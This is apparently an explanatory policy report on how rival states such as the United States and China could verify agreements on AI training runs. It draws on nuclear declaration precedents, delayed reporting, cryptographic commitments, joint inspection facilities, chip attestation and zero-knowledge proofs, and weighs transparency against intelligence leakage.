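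The rounding is too coarse to show that no material has gone into weapons. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that China has about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, which together with its enriched uranium might support about 1,000 warheads. Rounding one figure to the nearest 100 kilograms could hide up to 50 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 17 warheads at roughly 3 kilograms each.

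#### China's declarations

In its 1997 note, China committed to report separated plutonium but not the plutonium in used fuel. It declared zero for 1996, and the Institute for Science and International Security lists no declarations for 1997 or 1999. Every later declaration was also zero until at least the end of 2009, the last date covered in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China declared no civilian plutonium in 2008 and 2009* (2011).

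China sent its last declaration on September 18, 2017, as the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) records. The declaration reported 40.9 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 2016, a more exact figure than the form required. By March 2, 2026, China had not submitted any of its reports for 2017 to 2024.

China does not appear to have explained publicly why it stopped reporting its civil figures. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' report on China's nuclear policy, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), argues that transparency should be voluntary and that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability". This is a general position on nuclear weapons and does not give a reason for withholding civil figures.

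Outside analysts have focused on the timing. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes that China began expanding its capacity to produce plutonium shortly before the reports stopped. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues write in *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* that construction of China's first large fast reactor began in 2017. They estimate that a reactor of this type could produce 130 to 165 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

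The Pentagon says China intends to use its new reactors and reprocessing plants to make material for warheads, but China says the reactors are only for civilian use. Kristensen and colleagues note that some experts consider such reactors an inefficient way to make weapons plutonium. Albright and colleagues think they would be efficient and economical.

The evidence here doesn't establish why China stopped, but another possible reason is that its civil and military work shared a site. Before the declarations stopped, Zhang (2016), in *China and FM(C)T*, noted that China's civil pilot reprocessing plant was at Plant 404, a nuclear weapons complex, which could make China less willing to accept verification there. China also had only one small civil plant in operation, so a national total hid little more than a report on that plant would have.

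China's record suggests that a state may report a total while that total is small and stop when it is about to grow. A voluntary exchange of training totals could fail in the same way. But stopping has a drawback for the state, because China's missing reports now add to suspicion of its civil reactors.

A country that leaves a gap in its reporting is not always hiding something. The United States skipped its report for 2023, but its next one included some of the missing figures. Germany left out plutonium that its companies held abroad, apparently because it had no central record of it.

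States can also keep publishing figures but make them less detailed. Matsukubo's *Reference Material* describes how Japan's Atomic Energy Commission used to publish plutonium stocks for each facility, in addition to its national declaration. Since its release at the end of 2022, the commission has combined the holdings of Japan's two main nuclear organizations. Either organization could still subtract its own holdings to find the other's, but the public now gets less detail.

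### Trends and limits on single runs

Training totals could calm fears that a rival had suddenly expanded its training. If Washington suspected that China was using 30 units a quarter, a credible report of 3 would be reassuring even if it was wrong by 20%. Hiding the other 27 units would be hard, because they would need 2.7 million chips like those in the sample and several gigawatts of power.

Totals are much less useful for showing that each run obeyed a limit. Suppose the two countries agreed that no run should exceed 10^27 operations. A quarterly total of 3.1 × 10^27 could come from ten runs like the sample, all within the limit, or from one run at three times the limit. If the report also gave the number of runs, a reader could calculate how large any one of them might be:

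*largest possible run = total − (number of runs − 1) × reporting threshold*

If ten runs above 10^26 operations total 3.1 × 10^27, nine could be just over the threshold and the tenth could be as large as 2.2 × 10^27, so the report would not prove compliance. If the same total came from 25 such runs, none could exceed 7 × 10^26, so all of them would be within the limit.

Even that proof would depend on the total being true and complete. The plutonium guidelines give states no way to check one another's figures, and international inspectors safeguard only about 146 of the 379 tonnes declared for 2024. By contrast, Baker describes later treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union (then Russia) declared the number, types and locations of all the weapons covered. Each side could send inspectors to a listed base to compare what they found with the declaration.

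An inspector cannot tell from a national total which site to visit or which run to examine. If a country had four million chips, a secret run like the sample would use 2.5% of them, far less than the usual error in outside estimates of computing capacity. To find it, the rival would need information about individual sites, which a total leaves out.

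## Reporting after a delay

A government that must disclose details of individual runs could wait until they are less useful to its rival. Suppose the sample run starts on January 1, 2027. The provider files its report at home as usual, and the government passes it to the rival 180 days after the run ends, on September 27. Some entries are out of date by then, but others could help the rival for years.

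### How quickly each field ages

| Entry | When it loses most of its value | What an old entry still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and length of the run | Within months, as methods improve | How large a job the developer could organize |
| Start and end dates | When the developer releases the model | How often the developer trains |
| Chip type | When newer chips replace it | Whether restricted chips had reached the site |
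| Site | When the data center closes or changes its use | Where to recruit staff or attack a network |
| Links to suppliers and owners | When the contract or the ownership changes | Whom to investigate or put under pressure |
| State customer | Possibly not for many years | That an agency wanted its own model |

Researchers have tried to measure how quickly methods improve, but the other lifetimes in the table are judgments. A data center can't move, so in 2032 a spy could still use an address reported in 2027. The name of an intelligence agency on an old form could still lead a rival to people who worked on the run.

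A government could therefore set a separate delay for each field. It might disclose the dates on the day of the launch, the number of chips a year later, and the site only after the data center had closed.

### A halving time for efficiency data

Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor *g* each year. The time it takes to halve is:

*halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g*

If *g* is 3, the halving time is 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or 0.63 years (about 7.6 months). That is close to an older estimate by Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

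More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts *g* at about 6 by one method and 9 by another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute.

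The table shows how much of a run's original compute a developer would need to get the same result if they started when the rival read the report.

| *g* | Halving time | After one month | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 91% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 83% | 32% | 1% |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 71% | 13% | 0.03% |

If *g* is 10, a developer could match the sample run by late September with about 1.0 × 10^26 operations, or 32% of the run's 3.1 × 10^26. The run's methods are a little older than the delay suggests, because the developer chose most of them before the run began. Counting from January 1 lowers the share to 18%.

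A single value of *g* may not suit every run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from larger runs rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. If so, an agreement that stopped runs from growing would also make old reports go out of date more slowly.

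The halving time measures only how quickly a compute figure goes out of date, which is one part of the figure's intelligence value. An old figure can still show a rival government how many chips its competitor managed to use at once. An old report may also describe methods that the rival has not yet matched. With an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models, a six-month-old report on an American run would often still describe methods ahead of Chinese practice.

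Developers also sometimes publish recent data. Anthropic's loss curve, published on December 4, 2026, includes three unreleased models dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The same day, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations each. He accepted that this would hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the subject too important for secrecy, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He gave only an upper limit for the group, so competitors still don't know how much compute any one model used.

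### What a delay costs

A report that arrives 180 days after a 90-day run gives no warning. If the developer released the model on April 21, the earliest date in the forecast above, customers would by then have been using it for five months. If the developer began a run every four months, it would have finished a second run and be almost four weeks into a third.

The loss would be most serious if progress sped up sharply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, includes a case in which nobody holds back. In that case, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway to surpassing human scientists in every field, and only about three more months to get the rest of the way. A rival relying on reports with a 180-day delay could miss that entire second half. The three-month figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that more capable AI speeds up research as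 much as tenfold, so it is not a forecast.

| Delay after the run ends | Warning | Checking a limit | Building trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None of the run, but possibly some notice of the release | Can expose a breach before the model is widely available | Quick, but the rival gets fresh data |
| Six months | None | Can expose a breach, probably after the release | Moderate |
| Two years | None | Shows only whether a developer kept an old limit | Slow, but the rival gets little fresh data |

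A late check may also test a limit that no longer matters, because a fixed cap weakens as methods improve. If *g* is 10, a cap of 10^27 operations would have to fall to 3.2 × 10^26 after six months, and to 10^25 after two years, to keep restricting equally capable models. A report from two years ago could prove that a developer had obeyed the original cap while its newer, much smaller runs produced stronger models.

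The reporting threshold has the same problem. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have kept most of the Claude models of 2026 out of the reports, however short the delay. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers, even though McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Lowering the threshold may not work forever. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

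A delay harms trust least, because trust depends on a long record of accurate reports rather than on any single one. Even so, an American president who signed an agreement with a two-year delay at the start of a four-year term would see reports on only the first two years of runs before the term ended. During the delay, the rival could collect its own evidence from company accounts, satellite images and former employees, then compare each report with it. But the reporting government could study the same evidence and rewrite the report to match.

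### Sealing a report with a digital fingerprint

A cryptographic commitment prevents that kind of rewriting. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the message's fingerprint. The same message always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same fingerprint.

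The exchange would work as follows:

1. The reporting government completes the report and generates a long random number.
2. It puts the report and the random number through the hash function together.
3. It signs the fingerprint and gives it to the rival at once, but keeps the report and the random number secret.
4. After the agreed delay, it hands over both.
5. The rival puts them through the same hash function and checks that the result matches the fingerprint it already has.

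*fingerprint = hash(report + random number)*

Without the random number, the rival could find the report by guessing. Suppose it considers 200 possible numbers of chips, 241 possible lengths in days, 15 customers and 100 sites. These make about 72 million possible reports. A computer that tried a million a second would find the match within about 72 seconds. A random number of 256 binary digits multiplies the possibilities by about 10^77, which is far too many to search. The government has to use a new random number for each report, because opening one report would otherwise give the rival the number it needed to guess the rest.

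A commitment proves that a report has not changed, but it can't prove that the report was true. If the provider wrote 50,000 chips instead of 100,000, the fingerprint would still match the false report two years later. The commitment does make lying riskier, because the government has to choose its lie before it knows what the rival will discover. If an engineer later left the country with the data center's electricity bills, the government could not revise the number of chips to agree with them.

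The government could also try to seal several versions of a report and open whichever one later suited it. An agreement could prevent this by allowing only one signed fingerprint for each run or each quarter. If a government refused to open a report, its rival would at least know.

Commitments could restore some of the warning that a delay removes. If the government sent a fingerprint at the start of each run, the rival would learn at once that a run had begun, but nothing about its size, customer or site. A single fingerprint for all the runs in a quarter would also hide the number of runs, but it would give no warning.

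### An escrow scheme for nuclear declarations

Arms control researchers have considered cryptographic commitments for decades. In 1990, Richard Garwin proposed using them to declare NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), Glaser and Philippe suggested using them to encourage states to declare their warheads early.

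*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) gives the most detailed design and applies it to North Korea. The United States had asked North Korea for a full list of its nuclear weapons, materials and sites. North Korea had reason to fear that the list would serve as a target map if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the complete list at the start but reveal it one site at a time.

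The scheme lays a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea, spaced about a mile apart. Each point gets a fingerprint, which seals either the details of a site or a statement that there is nothing there. Only an estimated 100 to 200 points would contain a site. A computer then combines the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one fingerprint remains. North Korea would publish only that last fingerprint, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.

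To open one site, North Korea would hand over that site's details and the 18 other fingerprints needed to recalculate the final one. A matching result would prove that the site was on the original list without revealing the other sites. North Korea could also seal the details in layers, so that it could reveal a site's location and type first and the number of warheads only before an inspection. Each entry would also include a random number from the inspectors, to prove that North Korea sealed the entry after that number existed.

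Inspections would then test whether the list was true. Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would gain more confidence if it could pick sites at random, although North Korea might prefer to start with well-known ones. If the United States suspected a site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the site was on the list. Inspectors would visit a listed site later, as planned, but an unlisted site would lead to a special inspection. That risk gives North Korea a reason to make the list complete.

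Governments could use the same structure for training-run reports. Every known data center would have an entry each quarter, containing either a report or a statement that no reportable run took place. Each quarter's signed fingerprint could also cover the previous one, which would commit a government to its whole history of reports. This would work less well than in the nuclear case if companies rented chips in data centers abroad, because those data centers would be on another country's list or on none.

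The fingerprints have to stay secure for as long as the delay lasts. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under an older hash function, SHA-1. A government that could do this with reports could submit the fingerprint of one report and later reveal the other. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side choose a hash function it trusts and combining the two, so that the fingerprint is secure if either function is.

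### Opening a report early

An agreement could require a government to open a sealed report early if something raised an alarm. Suppose the two countries had capped runs at 10^27 operations, and satellite images in February suggested that the sample site was unusually busy. The reporting government could open only the number of chips and the planned length of the run, and keep the customer's name sealed. At full speed, 100,000 chips could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the run as declared would be within the cap. The rival could compare the number of chips with its satellite estimate, but would have to wait until the end of March to see whether the run stopped.

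If only the reporting government could trigger an early opening, it could calm a false alarm but would never expose its own cheating. A rival that could do so whenever it liked would have an incentive to invent alarms, since it would get the information the delay exists to protect. A yearly quota would limit this, though the two sides might argue over the number, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear inspections. Raising a real alarm also has a drawback for the rival, because it reveals what its satellites or spies have noticed.

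A joint body could decide instead, but a two-month vote would use up most of a 90-day run. Officials could also choose at random. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes a similar idea for missiles, in which a state uses a public random number generator to select silos and then shows, in view of satellites, that they are empty. If a country filed 40 sealed reports a year, five of them false, and had to open four at random, the chance of opening at least one false report would be 43%, though inspectors would still have to recognize it as false.

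None of these arrangements can guarantee that a report will be opened, because the report can't be reconstructed from its fingerprint. A government that wanted that guarantee would have to deposit an encrypted copy with outside trustees, who might abuse their access or lose the copy to a thief. Cryptographers have designed a partial safeguard, in which each record takes so much computation to unlock that the trustees could open a few but not all of them. It would offer less protection against a thief working for a government with a million AI chips, if the computation could be split among those chips.

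## Reporting only whether a rule was kept

A stricter arrangement than delaying the report would give the rival only the answer to an agreed question, such as "below the limit" or "tested as agreed", and never the report itself. Suppose the United States and China capped training runs at 10^27 operations. The sample run used about 3.1 × 10^26, so the rival would learn that it was below the limit, but not which chips it used, how long it took, who the customer was or where it ran.

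A perfect method of this kind would remove the trade-off between transparency and security. But someone or something has to examine the details to produce the answer. That could be staff both governments trust, or machines and mathematics that keep the details from everyone.

### A joint secretariat

The simplest version needs no new technology:

1. The compute provider sends its full report to a secretariat with staff from both countries.
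2. The staff compare the report with lists of chips and electricity records, and visit the site if something looks wrong.
3. The secretariat tells both governments that the run was below the limit, that it was above it, or that the staff could not decide.

The staff see everything, so protecting the information depends on rules that bind them. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement bars the agency from passing what it learns to other states, with a narrow exception for its governing board and for staff who need the information. A country can also reject individual inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, and the convention lets a host country remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers when another country demands an inspection at short notice. Logging off computers would be of little use in an AI data center, because inspectors would be there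 to check the computers.

Inspectors learn from conversation too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the convention explicitly lets them interview a site's staff. An engineer who confirmed the length of a training run might also mention why it started late.

The INF Treaty inspections show that a narrow check can work between rivals. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). The Americans X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, according to *If you can't trust then verify*. At missile bases, inspectors used a device that told missile types apart by measuring neutrons (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

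In 2019 someone leaked an internal engineering assessment from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the chemical inspections. The assessment concerned a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The organization's investigators concluded the next year that two former officials had broken its confidentiality rules. The leak involved a disputed finding rather than a company's secrets, but a secretariat that held training-run reports would face the same risk from any employee who disagreed with its decisions.

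Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* explains that IAEA inspectors receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies about possible secret sites. An AI secretariat that accepted such tips would catch more cheating, but the reporting country might wonder what the staff gave the agencies in return.

*Who Watches?*, a short study of past agreements by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, finds that inspectors from international institutions play a disproportionate role where the parties are adversaries. The study takes this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters. It recommends that governments begin with direct oversight of laboratories while they build the international institution.

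### A data center that both sides inspect

A jointly inspected data center could take over much of the secretariat's work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both governments examine its machines and software before it handles any secrets. Narrow-purpose devices in ordinary data centers would supply it with evidence of what the chips there had been doing.

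Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives a more detailed design:

1. Devices on the data center's network cables record the traffic. The developer keeps the records, and the rival gets only their digital fingerprints.
2. The rival later picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer must put the matching records into a secure facility.
3. The facility repeats that part of the computation on two sets of machines, one trusted by each side, and compares the results.
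4. The facility releases an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

Nobody on the rival's side sees the records. The rival has to trust the facility to answer correctly, and the developer has to trust that the facility will release only that answer.

Random checks keep the cost down. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *k* checks is:

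*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k*

With 3,200 checks, the facility has a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of them are false. If the developer divided the records of the sample run into a million equal pieces, repeating 3,200 of them would take 0.32% of the original computing, or about 690,000 chip-hours. At the earlier rent of $2 per chip-hour, each side would pay about $1.4 million for computing, compared with $432 million for the run itself. The buildings, guards and engineers would cost extra.

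Small differences in arithmetic complicate the comparison. AI chips do many low-precision calculations at once, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips process together. If the facility tolerates small mismatches, some doubt remains. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a checker can reproduce a finished model's output exactly if the operator also records these settings, so the comparison either passes or fails. The paper does not show this for training.

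Engineers are still testing parts of such systems on a small scale. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that records network traffic and repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

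Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computations if they tried today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reached that view under pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers and that militaries will use the same chips. The forecast still depends on governments paying for the work.

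### Attestation by the chips

A chip can also produce evidence about its own work. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that a secure chip records which software runs and restricts what that software can do. An outsider can then get this information from the chip instead of relying on its operator.

In the usual design, the manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside the chip. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. This process, called remote attestation, lets the outsider check which program is running without seeing the developer's code or data.

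The method could cover a whole training run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design in which ordinary chips do the training while a secure processor repeats a random selection of the steps. If a result differs by more than an agreed tolerance, the processor stops the run. Otherwise it issues a certificate at the end. The design is meant to prove that a developer protected the people in its training data, but an agreement could use the same procedure to show that a developer had followed a declared training plan.

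Companies already sell chips with such features, and Google has tried them in an audit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses the pilot, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and involved the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The pilot's report puts the extra computing at under 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements of the H100, and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main expense. The auditors could not inspect all the code. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, so an outsider still had to trust Google, which a Chinese ministry would be unlikely to do.

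Confidential computing may slow training more than the pilot suggests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that the slowdown can be substantial for data-heavy training, because the chips must encrypt everything that enters or leaves them.

Rivals would also need to trust the chip itself. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design for arms control, despite decades of talks, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) look for ways around that problem in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. This processor would produce checkable claims about what the chip had done and could also enforce agreed rules.

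Two rival groups of countries could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. A device using both would lock if their outputs ever differed. Each group could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor, although both would still have to trust the casing that protects the comparison.

Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. If it had tampered with 100,000, enough for the sample run, the sample would almost certainly include several.

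Aarne and Petrie suggest, only as an illustration, that the extra cost might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price if each device had two processors. If rents rose in proportion, the sample run would cost $22 million to $43 million more. Nobody has yet built a version that rival states accept, and existing commercial chips were not designed for that purpose. Baker and colleagues warn that, until researchers make substantial progress, a state could probably get around both on-chip checks and external devices.

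### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that their colors differ. Ben puts the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

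Computers can do something similar with long calculations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three kinds of proof:

| Kind of proof | What it establishes | Possible use in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | A particular sealed model produced this output | The model on sale is the one that passed a test |
| Training | Each step of the run used the sealed data and weights | A declared run followed the agreed plan |
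| Audit | The training or the finished model has a stated property | A model reaches, or stays below, a given score |

To show that it kept to a compute limit, the developer would commit to its data and weights with a cryptographic fingerprint and prove each step of the training. It can combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. If the certificate proved that the run used fewer than 10^27 operations, the rival would learn only that fact.

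How much a rival learns depends partly on how negotiators word the statement to be proved. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that sealed weights reach a claimed score on a public set of test texts. The auditor sees the score and the model's declared architecture, but learns nothing else about the weights. If the score was the model's loss, a rival that knew the run's compute could use it to estimate the developer's algorithmic efficiency. Proving only that the loss was above 0.75 would reveal less than proving that it was 0.80.

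The proofs still require a great deal of computation for large models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls them computationally prohibitive even for running a model with tens of billions of parameters. One reason, according to *IMMACULATE* (2026), is that existing systems restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which modern AI chips do inefficiently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points out that developers train models much less often than they run them, so they could wait longer for a proof of training. Audit proofs may also require less computation, because for some of them the amount does not grow with the number of training steps.

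If a test needs a person's opinion, proving that it was done as agreed is harder than proving that a training run stayed below a limit. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method works for every calculation that depends on an outside source, such as an expert's judgment or a laboratory experiment. Such a method becomes possible if the source digitally signs each answer. For example, an expert panel could sign its verdict on a model's answers about biological weapons, and a power meter could sign its readings. Both governments would then have to trust the signer, who would also see the questions.

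A proof about one run can't show that there were no other runs. To rule those out, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a site's declared work with physical measurements such as power use. They also list whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. States could use these sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

### What a yes or no still reveals

A single yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. The average amount depends on what the rival already believed:

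*information in bits = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)*

Here *p* is the probability the rival gave to "below the limit" before hearing the answer. If *p* is 50%, the answer carries one bit on average, and if *p* is 95%, it carries only 0.29 bits. By the same measure, the customer's name would carry 3.9 bits if 15 companies were equally likely, and the site would carry 6.6 bits if 100 sites were equally likely.

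Bits do not measure intelligence value, though. The single bit "above the limit" could start a crisis, while an address might change nothing.

Each new answer about a run can narrow a rival's estimate of the run's size. Suppose a rival knows only that the sample run was between the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and the cap of 10^27. It then learns whether the run stayed under each of five more limits, each set at the geometric mean of the remaining range.

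| Limit, × 10^26 operations | Answer | Remaining range, × 10^26 | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | Below | 1.00–3.16 | 3.2 |
| 1.78 | Above | 1.78–3.16 | 1.8 |
| 2.37 | Above | 2.37–3.16 | 1.3 |
| 2.74 | Above | 2.74–3.16 | 1.15 |
| 2.94 | Above | 2.94–3.16 | 1.07 |

Each answer takes the square root of the remaining ratio, so after *n* answers:

*top ÷ bottom = (starting ratio)^(1 ÷ 2^n)*

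After three answers, the rival can estimate the run's total compute more narrowly than it could from the number of chips and the length of the run, which would leave its highest estimate about 1.7 times its lowest. After five answers, it knows the total to within about 4%. If it then learned the number of chips and the length of the run from another source, it could calculate that the developer's utilization was between 38% and 41%, a figure the sample report did not include.

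An agreement could produce such a series of answers without anyone planning it. Negotiators might set different limits for different safety tests, or one side might ask whether last year's runs would have passed a proposed new cap. Negotiators could prevent this by fixing the limit before a run starts and allowing one answer per run. Neither side could then use old runs to judge a new cap.

Combining answers would also reveal less. If an agreement had six rules, separate yes-or-no answers could reveal up to six bits, while a single answer on whether the developer kept all six could reveal only one. A single answer for all of a quarter's runs would hide even more, including the number of runs. But if the answer was no, the rival would not know which run or rule to ask about, and the two governments would need a procedure for finding out.

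### Checking the monitor

Even a well-chosen question gives little protection if the monitor secretly collects more than it needs. Daley therefore proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. He does not think a promise that inspectors will ignore other information is enough.

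*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would meet part of this requirement without either side having to trust the other's processor. It would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world and send the rival only fingerprints of the traffic. A passive optical splitter would give the developer a copy of the signal sent to the rival, so the developer could check every bit.

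The device is designed for data centers with around 100,000 chips or more. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. They focus on data centers that serve users, and their device records what enters and leaves rather than the training itself.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents a similar system, which lets an AI provider release information derived from a user's data only if it creates a record that the user can inspect. A government could demand the same kind of record from a joint facility. However, the system was built for companies and their users, and a foreign intelligence service has far more resources than either.

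Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He does not think it shows that a whole monitoring system would be filterable, and he concedes that success against a hostile state "remains conjecture". No safeguard in the system could control what a rival inferred from its own satellites and spies. For example, the rival would keep its photographs of a joint facility even if the facility deleted its records after giving an answer.

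He wants the two countries to start testing the methods before they negotiate a treaty, so that both know what each method detects and what it leaks. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on similar work for nuclear tests, a pace he considers far too slow for AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also finds verification research suitable for cooperation between rivals, but warns that one side could hide a backdoor in anything the two build together.
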